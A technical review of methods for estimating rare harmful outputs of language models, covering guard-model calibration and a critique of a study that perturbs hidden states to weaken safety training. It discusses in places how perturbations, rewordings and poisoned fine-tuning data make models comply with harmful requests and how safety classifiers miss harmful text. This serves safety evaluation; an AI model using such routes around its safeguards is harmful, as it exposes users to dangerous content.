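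### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced *low probability estimation* for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often small models, with one, two and four layers, would assign the highest probability to a particular token when given random prompts. Greedy decoding always outputs the most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompts. They chose tokens that were the most likely output for between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per prompt distribution. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 model runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

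One family of methods uses *importance sampling*. Instead of drawing prompts from the original distribution p, the researcher draws them from a distribution q that produces the rare output more often, and corrects for this with weights:

estimate = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x), over prompts x drawn from q

Here f(x) is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, each sample of it is given a weight of 1/1,000.

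The other family, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a prompt that produces the output. The more successful version records the model's final hidden state for many prompts, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines the first part from one prompt with the second part from another. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial hidden states. The estimate is the share of these states that would make the target token the most likely.

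Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation, because for some outputs it is practically impossible to find a prompt that produces them. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs and prompts made of independently chosen tokens, whereas developers worry about long harmful responses.

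Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-tested the same models and tokens. They found that the importance sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate probabilities, probably because uncorrelated parts of a hidden state need not be independent. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, so that six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an estimate of one in a million. It was less biased, but its individual estimates varied more. A developer who would much rather overestimate a danger than miss it might therefore prefer activation extrapolation.

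Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. For a single request, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful response, however it is worded. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each harmful response by its likelihood under the original model divided by its likelihood under the altered one. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and the altered model was 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

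In this method, a judge decides which responses are harmful, and the likelihoods only correct for sampling from an altered model instead of the original. The method's estimates of how often the original model responds harmfully agreed with those from plain sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They can still be too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful response that the original tends to produce.

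The estimates changed greatly when another model reworded the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 under the worst of 25 rewordings. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm a probability as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², but they would probably include harmful responses to the reworded request. A low probability of harm for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts that ask for the same thing.

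Even without token probabilities, researchers can estimate some rare behaviours by breaking them into more common steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this for extremely long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their estimates depended heavily on how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

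### Forecasting from small samples

A developer also needs to know what will happen across far more queries than anyone can test. If query i has a probability pᵢ of leading to a harmful response, the probability of at least one harmful response across n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 500,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is 99.3%, although no single query is likely to cause harm.

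Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast these risks from the most dangerous queries in a small test set. In most of their experiments, they scored one fixed harmful response to each query. They found that the NLL of this response for the most dangerous query tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the lowest NLL is 20 nats among 100 queries and 14 among 1,000, the factor is 0.7, and the forecast is 9.8 nats for 10,000 queries and 6.9 for 100,000. The highest probability of the response thus rises from about two in a billion among 100 queries to one in a thousand among 100,000.

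Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from Claude models. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the success probability of the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Each forecast relies on just ten of the tested queries, so an unusual test set can make it inaccurate. It also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

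Jones and colleagues point out that the fixed response is only a proxy, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. This suggests that the approach does not depend on scoring a single wording, but sampling takes much more compute.

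Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast misbehaviour without using likelihoods. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 responses per 100,000 but found in 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They set the detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000, so a new problem occurring once in 100,000 responses could go unnoticed. Likelihood-based methods can detect rarer harmful responses, but only those that someone has thought to score or search for.

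### When the first token and the text disagree

It normally takes many samples to estimate how often a model refuses. A common shortcut is to look only at the probabilities of the first token, since many refusals begin with the same few words. Multiple-choice tests often use a similar shortcut, comparing the probabilities of the answer letters without generating any text.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the answer letter that had the highest first-token probability with the answer the model then wrote. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13% for the 70B version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. For example, the 7B model refused every question on moral scenarios in MMLU, but the first-token method still assigned it an answer each time. The first token can also match an answer letter that the model did not choose.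 *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the answer is C.

The problem also affects newer models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed Qwen3 models a multiple-choice question and asked how many out of 100 readers would get it right. The models usually started by answering the quoted question, so the first token was a letter. The scoring method ignored the letters and compared only the permitted numbers, which had almost no probability. If two options have probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹², rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75, which look like ordinary probabilities.

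The resulting forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.49. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scoring the next token raised the average to 0.62. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the options' total probability before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but the score may still be useful. In another of their tests, rescaled probabilities for "True" and "False" ranked answers well even though the two words together had almost no probability.

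The first token's probability can also reflect a preference among openings that has little effect on what follows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on maths problems. When the researchers forced it to start with its twentieth most likely token, with a probability of about three in ten million, it answered correctly almost as often.

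There is evidence that the first token can be informative about refusals. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) trained a simple classifier on the log probabilities of all the candidates for the first token, or the top 20 for hosted models. It sorted about 3,000 chats into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation with 97% to 99.8% accuracy. But the "refusal" label came from the type of prompt, so a harmful request was labeled "refusal" even if the tested model complied. The results show that first-token probabilities identify harmful requests very well, but not that they reveal the rare cases where the model complies. Kainan and Zychlinski also left the reasoning empty for reasoning models, so the results don't show what those models would do after thinking.

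### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Another approach is to use the probability a model assigns to a safety label. *Guard models* are language models trained to label a user's prompt or another model's response, using labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". The researcher rescales the probabilities of the two labels to sum to 1 and treats the higher one as the guard's confidence. Unlike the likelihood of a response, this number is about safety, but researchers still need to test its calibration.

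Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for responses. On prompts designed to get around safety training, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score of 0.93, but its ECE was 0.35. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a newer guard, also combines good classification with unreliable confidence. The best-calibrated guard in that paper's comparison had an average ECE of 0.088.

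A classifier can have a low ECE and still miss harmful content. If 5% of texts are harmful and a classifier calls every text safe with 95% confidence, its ECE is zero, but it misses every harmful text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a less extreme case from tests of six general-purpose models and four guards on seven sets of about 200 texts. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful texts. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8%, but flagged 85% of harmless texts. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Adjusting the temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but changed no verdicts, so they missed the same harmful texts as before. The guards were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful texts of kinds they were not designed to detect.

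About half of the texts in Hu's test were harmful, which is useful for comparing models but unlike most real traffic. A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on such a balanced set might give a text a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of real texts are harmful, and harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in the test, the true chance is about 8%. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the classifier for the share of harmful content it will encounter in use.

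Guards that reason first have the same problem as other reasoning models, whose final answer mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that output only a label had an ECE of 0.043, or 0.015 after temperature scaling. For a reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless texts, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

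A classifier's calibration can also break down when its inputs change. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple toxicity classifier on a language model's hidden states, then added noise to those vectors. Accuracy fell to 52%, about the level of guessing, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. At the highest noise level, the ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.226. For random noise, the change that made the classifier fail was much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes noise of 0.02 as 2% of a vector's length, but its formula adds that amount to each of roughly 900 coordinates, so the combined noise is about 60% of the vector's length.

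## What a change in likelihood says about a perturbed model

Scoring a reference response before and after an *internal perturbation*, a change to a model's hidden states or weights, takes two passes through the model and no judge. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) interpret a higher negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the original response as "a greater deviation from the model's original behavior". That interpretation is sound if behaviour means the exact probabilities of different wordings. But a change in likelihood only loosely limits how much the model's refusal of harmful requests can have changed, and a harmless perturbation can raise the NLL more than a dangerous one.

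### Four choices behind a claim of robustness

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which someone changes. The definition also requires a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier, and a tolerance, which is the most the target may move. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) allows perturbations of any component of a system, so modifiers can include hidden states and weights as well as inputs. A claim that a language model is robust to internal perturbations therefore depends on the choice of target, modifier, domain and tolerance.

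A model can pass a test with one type of perturbation and fail a test with another. The types include adding random noise to a layer, adding a vector that an attacker has computed, switching off neurons and rounding the weights.

The size of the perturbation matters as much and is easy to misstate, and Sahoo and colleagues misstated the size of their noise. A full description also includes which layers and token positions the researcher perturbs, and whether this happens once or before every new token.

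The researcher also has to decide which behaviour must persist. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, gives the example of a video filter for children, where blocking some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A test of that filter should therefore check that few harmful videos get through, even if the filter starts to block more acceptable ones. For a language model, the behaviour could be an exact wording, a factual answer, a refusal or a low rate of harmful responses.

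The last choice is between the average and the worst case. Freiesleben and Grote's formula uses the worst case. If D is the set of allowed perturbations, d is a distance between behaviours and α is the tolerance, the model is robust if

d(original behaviour, behaviour under δ) ≤ α, for every δ in D

An average version requires only that the mean of d over D is at most α. Suppose one direction in 1,000 makes a model comply with every harmful request and the other 999 have no effect. A random direction raises the compliance rate by 0.1 percentage points on average, but the worst one raises it to 100%. The average is a reasonable guide to the risk from random faults, but not to the risk from an attacker who can search for the worst direction.

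### From one response to the KL divergence

Let p be the original model and q the perturbed one. The *likelihood shift* of a response y to a prompt x is its NLL under the perturbed model minus its NLL under the original:

shift(y) = −ln q(y | x) + ln p(y | x) = ln [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

If the probability of a refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.45, its shift is 0.69 nats. A response that becomes more likely has a negative shift. The average shift over the original model's own responses is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from p to q:

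KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) × shift(y), over all responses y

Unlike a single shift, the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every response.

Researchers estimate the KL divergence between the original and perturbed models by sampling responses from the original model and averaging the drop in their log-likelihood. This estimate is correct on average but can be noisy. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared versions of GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for one sample on a typical single prompt (0.16 × √512), which is more than half of the estimated divergence.

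Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, over the whole vocabulary, at each position in a sampled response and adding up the results. This estimate is never negative, and in the same test its standard deviation was 0.11, about what the ordinary estimate would give with twice as many samples. It requires all the logits from both models, but anyone who can perturb a model's hidden states has access to those.

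Many studies score a greedy response instead of a sample, which gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Suppose a model has two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a perturbation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The greedy response has a shift of −0.29 nats and the other has a shift of 0.69, so the KL divergence is 0.10. Scoring the greedy response would give −0.29 every time. In other cases, the greedy response's shift is higher than the KL divergence.

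The KL divergence also depends on the size of the perturbation. Suppose that changing a hidden state by a vector of length r changes the logits by a vector of length at most Lr. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) proves that, at a temperature of 1, the KL divergence between the original and perturbed output probabilities is at most L²r²/4. Halving the perturbation therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. With L = 2, for example, the bound is 0.04 nats when r = 0.2 and 0.01 nats when r = 0.1. In practice, L is hard to find, and it can be very large when many layers lie between the perturbation and the output.

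### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Suppose the original model never gives an unsafe response to some prompt, and the perturbed model gives a safe one with probability a. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove an identity that, for these two models, becomes

KL(p ‖ q) = −ln a + KL(p ‖ q_safe)

Here q_safe is the perturbed model restricted to its safe responses, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The identity holds because each safe response's probability under q is its probability under q_safe multiplied by a, which adds −ln a to every shift.

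Lee and colleagues use the identity to choose training data for reasoning models and do not apply it to perturbations, but doing so takes only one more step. The last term cannot be negative, so −ln a is at most KL(p ‖ q), and therefore

P(unsafe response from the perturbed model) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p ‖ q))

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats limits the probability of an unsafe response to about 10%. At 1 nat the limit is 63%, and at 5 nats it is 99%.

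The perturbed model reaches this limit if the perturbation reduces the probability of every safe response by the same proportion. Suppose the original model has two refusals with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the perturbed model gives them 0.81 and 0.09, leaving 0.10 for a harmful answer. The KL divergence is 0.105 nats, which gives a limit of exactly 10%. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves the same equality for a model that mixes good and bad behaviour with no responses in common. If a perturbation also changes how the model words its refusals, the rewording adds to the KL divergence, and the true risk is below the limit.

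The guarantee is much weaker for long responses, because the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. A perturbation that adds 0.02 nats per token raises perplexity by only 2%, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 4 nats, at which point up to 98% of responses could be unsafe. Lowering that limit to 1% would require an average of about 0.00005 nats per token. A perturbation of 0.02 nats per token may well be harmless, but its KL divergence is not enough to show that.

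Few models are perfectly safe to begin with. A more general limit comes from sorting all responses into two groups, safe and unsafe, which can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses this kind of reduction to yes/no events in its proofs. If the probability of an unsafe response is u in the original model and v in the perturbed one, then

u ln(u / v) + (1 − u) ln[(1 − u) / (1 − v)] ≤ KL(p ‖ q)

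The largest v that satisfies this is the new limit. For a model that initially gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows up to 13%, and 1 nat allows up to 65%. Even 0.01 nats allows up to 3.1%, a threefold increase in risk.

When u is unknown, two standard inequalities limit how much the probability of any kind of response can rise. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) states both:

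Pinsker: rise ≤ √(KL / 2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: rise ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in an event's probability to 22 percentage points, but from 2 nats upwards it sets no limit. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is always below 100 points, though at 5 nats it is 99.7. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is the tighter of the two up to about 1.59 nats.

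*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a method of fine-tuning a model on users' data. The rate of harmful responses can rise by at most √(2 × KL), plus a term for harmful training text that a safety classifier misses. At 0.5 nats or more, √(2 × KL) is at least 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the rate. The guarantee uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(q ‖ p), which averages over the changed model's responses.

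The direction of the KL divergence matters most for new kinds of harm. Suppose unsafe responses go from one in a million in the original model, p, to one in a hundred in the changed model, q, and nothing else changes. KL(p ‖ q) is 0.010 nats, while KL(q ‖ p) is 0.082, because it averages over the changed model's responses, which include harmful ones that the original almost never gave. However, estimating KL(q ‖ p) requires samples from the changed model, which a researcher could also check for harm directly.

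An average over prompts can hide severe failures on a few of them. If the KL divergence averages 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts and the original model was safe on all of them, the perturbed model's average probability of an unsafe response is at most 10%. But ten of the prompts could have a divergence of 10 nats each, which is enough to allow a near-certain unsafe response on all ten.

Because these limits are so loose, estimating the probability of harm directly is often better. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard confidence interval for proportions. If a perturbed model gives 300 sampled responses to a prompt and none is harmful, the interval puts the probability of harm below 1% with 95% confidence. Reaching the same limit through likelihood would require a KL divergence of about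 0.01 nats for the whole response and a perfectly safe original model. For harm too rare to appear in samples, Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible continuations, starting with the branches most likely to be harmful, as judged from the model's hidden states. This gives a proven lower limit on the probability of harm.

### Two refusals and one harmful answer

An invented example shows how the likelihood shift and the KL divergence can both rank perturbations in the wrong order. A model has three possible responses to a harmful request, two of them refusals in different words. One perturbation swaps the probabilities of the refusals, and another makes the harmful answer 20 times as likely:

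| Model | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer | Shift of refusal A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Refusals swapped | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| Harm increased | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Researchers would normally score refusal A because it is the greedy response. The perturbation that increases harm barely changes its likelihood. Swapping the refusals shifts that likelihood almost 18 times as much, although the model stays exactly as safe. Sampling more responses would not solve the problem, because the full KL divergence ranks the two perturbations in the same order.

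These results are consistent with the guarantees. For a model that starts with a 1% chance of harm, a KL divergence of 1.87 nats allows that chance to rise to as much as 86%, but the actual figure is 1%. A divergence of 0.29 nats allows up to 28%, and the actual figure is 20%. The guarantees limit the damage that a perturbation of a given KL divergence could do, but a perturbation can produce a large divergence by changing only the wording of the output.

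Grouping responses by meaning corrects the ranking of the two changes. With both refusals in one semantic class, the KL divergence is zero when the refusals swap probabilities and 0.18 nats when harmful output becomes more likely. But grouping usually requires sampling, so it loses the main advantage of scoring a single fixed response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed both kinds of change in real models, although they changed the weights by training rather than by adding noise. They used direct preference optimization, which can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor. In one set of experiments, they trained models on a single prompt that asked for a one-word answer.

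Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, while variants such as lower-case "yes" gained. Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" only from 0.98 to 0.39, but the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". These probabilities are averages over ten prompts. The log-probability fell by about 3.5 nats when the model changed the spelling of its answer, but by only about 0.9 nats when it partly changed the answer itself.

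Razin and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of its own responses and always preferring a refusal to a non-refusal. Its refusal rate on those requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training often lowered the likelihood of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. The preferred refusals also became less likely on average. This rise in NLL accompanied a real loss of safety, but the NLL alone could not have distinguished that loss from a change of wording.

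### When a bad response stays likely

The likelihood shift measures whether a response stays likely, regardless of whether the response was good. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a harmful response that has probability 0.95. If a perturbation lowers this to 0.94, the shift is only 0.01 nats, and the model counts as robust. A perturbation that makes the model refuse, lowering the harmful response's probability to 0.05, produces a shift of 2.94 nats, and the model counts as fragile. The same applies when the model confidently repeats a misconception.

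*Machine Learning Testing* defines robustness as the difference in correctness before and after a perturbation, so a system that is always wrong could be perfectly robust. Tamponi and colleagues assume that developers have already established how well the system performs under normal conditions. For likelihood, the equivalent step is to check that each reference response is correct or safe before using it.

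Training methods that rely on the KL divergence need a similar safeguard. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan et al., 2026) switches off the neurons that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and penalizes the resulting change in the model's output probabilities. On its own, this penalty would be zero for a model that complied with every harmful request with or without those neurons, so the method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests in both conditions.

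A safe reference response can also stay likely in a model that has become unsafe, if the model writes harmful text after that response. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* describes models that learned from altered training data to refuse a harmful request and then answer it. In such a model, the likelihood shift of a reference refusal can be close to zero if the refusal is scored without its end token. Including the end token corrects this. If the probability of stopping after the refusal falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the end token alone adds 2.94 nats to the shift.

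## A study that used likelihood to probe safety training

In June 2025, Gu and colleagues used the likelihood shift to test how well safety training withstands changes to a model's hidden states. They note that NLL usually reflects a model's confidence in a sequence, and use it to measure how these perturbations change the probability of the model's original, safe response. They also had an AI judge decide whether the perturbed models' new responses were safe. Under perturbation, the NLL of the original responses rose and unsafe responses became more common. These results suggest that a rise in NLL indicates weaker safety, but the study's figures only partly support this.

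### Why the study scores the safe response

Many attacks on safety training try to raise the probability of a harmful opening that the attacker has chosen. Gu and colleagues instead score the model's own safe response. They do this because the same measure applies to every request and model, and because nobody has to write harmful targets, which takes work and can bias the results.

The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, which raise the loss on the correct label until the classifier picks another. Text has no fixed labels, but Gu and colleagues argue that responses to harmful requests are effectively binary, since a model either refuses or complies.

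The analogy is imperfect because a refusal has many wordings. If a two-label classifier lowers "cat" from 0.9 to 0.4, "dog" must rise to 0.6. But if a language model lowers the probability of one refusal, the lost probability can go to another refusal instead of a harmful answer, as in the earlier example of two refusals that swapped probabilities.

This problem may be smaller for refusals than for other text. *Safety Instincts* (2025) tested four safety-trained models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities was 0.37 to 0.68 lower in safe refusals than in harmful responses across the models. If few tokens are plausible at each step, one refusal holds more of the total probability of refusing, so a large drop in its likelihood is more likely to mean that the model refuses less. But these models'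 hidden states were unperturbed, and a perturbation could spread the probability over refusals that the original model rarely produced.

### The design and the main results

Gu and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models on the first 100 harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two larger Llama chat models, and four reasoning models. The researchers perturbed every layer, one at a time, which gave 2,800 responses for a model with 28 layers and 43,200 across all models. The perturbations were either random or directed. They used QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, as the judge.

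The study summarizes the judge's verdicts in two ways. The worst-layer rate is the share of requests that got an unsafe response at whichever layer had the highest share. The any-layer rate is the share of requests that got an unsafe response at one or more layers. With random perturbations, the results for six of the models were:

| Model | Unperturbed | Worst layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
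| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that perturbation brings the base and instruction-tuned versions much closer together, and that safety training therefore leaves a hidden weakness. The any-layer rates fit this description, but the worst-layer rates fit it less well. In the worst-layer rates, the gap between the two Llama 3.1 models narrowed only from 31 to 24 percentage points, and the gap between the two Qwen models widened from 15 to 20.

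The study plots the NLL for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Random perturbations consistently raised the NLL of the original responses, and directed ones raised it further. In a separate test of the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 20 requests, the NLL also changed more sharply under directed perturbations than random ones.

### Divergence along the response

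Gu and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and perturbed models at each of the first 20 positions. The divergence grew steadily over the response, and they conclude that the effects of the perturbation accumulate.

That may be true, but the calculation can't show it, because each model was continuing its own text. Once the two texts differ, the next-token probabilities would differ even if the models were identical. Suppose one copy of a model starts its refusal with "I" and another copy starts with "Sorry". If "can't" has a probability of 0.9 after "I" and 0.01 after "Sorry", the KL divergence at the second token is at least 3.8 nats, even though the copies are identical. This effect can grow as the texts diverge. Scoring both models on the same text, as Amini and colleagues do, would remove it.

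The direction of the divergence is also unclear. The formula in the paper averages over the original model's probabilities, but the label on the plot describes an average over the perturbed model's.

### Seeds, attempts and size

Random perturbations differ from one random seed to the next, and Gu and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating the test on the two Llama 3.1 8B models with three seeds. The any-layer rates hardly moved. The worst-layer rates moved a lot:

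| Seed | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (used in the main results) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The instruction-tuned model looks clearly safer than the base model with the first seed, but less safe with the third. The range from 0.42 to 0.65 is about as large as the effect of safety training in the main results, though Gu and colleagues describe the variation as not substantial. A single seed is therefore not enough to rank models by their worst layer.

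The any-layer rate is more stable partly because it is close to its maximum. It is also based on at least 28 perturbed responses per request, compared with one from the unperturbed model, and the results of Angell and colleagues show that extra attempts can produce unsafe responses without any perturbation. A fairer baseline would sample the unperturbed model as many times per request as it has layers.

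The paper describes its perturbations as small, but its formula makes each one as long as the hidden state it changes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that small random changes to a model's weights left its safety intact, but that safety collapsed abruptly once the changes exceeded a certain size. If hidden states behave similarly, a test at one large size could find a model unsafe even though it would withstand smaller perturbations. Gu and colleagues varied the size when they mapped the NLL of the 3B model, but they report no unsafe rates for the intermediate sizes, so it is unknown whether the NLL could be used to predict such a collapse.

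### Where NLL and the unsafe rate disagree

Directed perturbations offer the best test of the link in the study, because they raised the NLL more than random ones of the same size did. If a higher NLL indicates weaker safety, they should also have produced more unsafe responses. The plots of NLL and the table of unsafe rates cover the same four models, so the comparison is fair. The worst-layer rates were:

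| Model | Random | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Three of the four models behaved as expected, and the exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Gu and colleagues report a higher NLL for this model too, but its unsafe responses didn't increase as expected. The worst-layer rate fell from 0.69 to 0.64, which is well within the variation between seeds and so doesn't show that the directed perturbation made the model safer. The any-layer rate was 0.99 in both conditions and had almost no room to rise.

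The 41-point rise in the instruction-tuned Llama is too large for the choice of seed alone to explain. The directed perturbation added 17 points even compared with the most damaging of the three random seeds.

The exception may have occurred because many of the base model's original responses were unsafe. The judge rated 49% of them unsafe before any perturbation, and the plots appear to include all 100 requests. For about half of the requests, a higher NLL would therefore mean that the model had become less likely to give its original, unsafe response. Gu and colleagues call the scored text the original safe response, which is reasonable for the instruction-tuned models but not for the base model.

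Degenerate text can also make the two measurements diverge. Without a rescaling step, the perturbations sometimes made the Llama models produce such text. The average perplexity of the instruction-tuned Llama's responses was 886 for the original model, 702 under rescaled perturbations and more than 620,000 without rescaling. The figure of 886 is hard to explain, since it implies that a typical token in the model's normal output had a probability of about 0.001. A few extreme responses may dominate the average.

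Under the judge's instructions, a nonsensical response counts as safe if it poses no potential harm. This rule sensibly stops gibberish from inflating the unsafe rate. But a perturbation strong enough to destroy a model's language would give the original refusal an enormous NLL, and under this rule the unsafe rate would drop to zero. The unsafe rate could therefore rise with the NLL at first and then fall, and models with the same NLL could differ greatly in safety. Rescaling makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

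### How far to trust the judge

Gu and colleagues chose the judge by comparing three candidates' labels with human labels on 100 responses from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. QwQ-32B agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 69% and GPT-4 62%.

These percentages don't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. In the main results, however, the judge flagged 11% of the same model's unperturbed responses to the same 100 requests as unsafe. If the human labels cover those responses, at most 11 of the judge's 21 errors were false alarms, and at least 10 were unsafe responses that it missed. The true unsafe rate before perturbation could then be anywhere from 10% to 32%, so the true size of the increase is uncertain.

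False alarms matter most for the any-layer rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, and its errors are independent across layers. In a model with 32 layers, 81% of requests would get at least one false alarm even if every response were safe. The real effect is probably smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, but the study doesn't estimate it.

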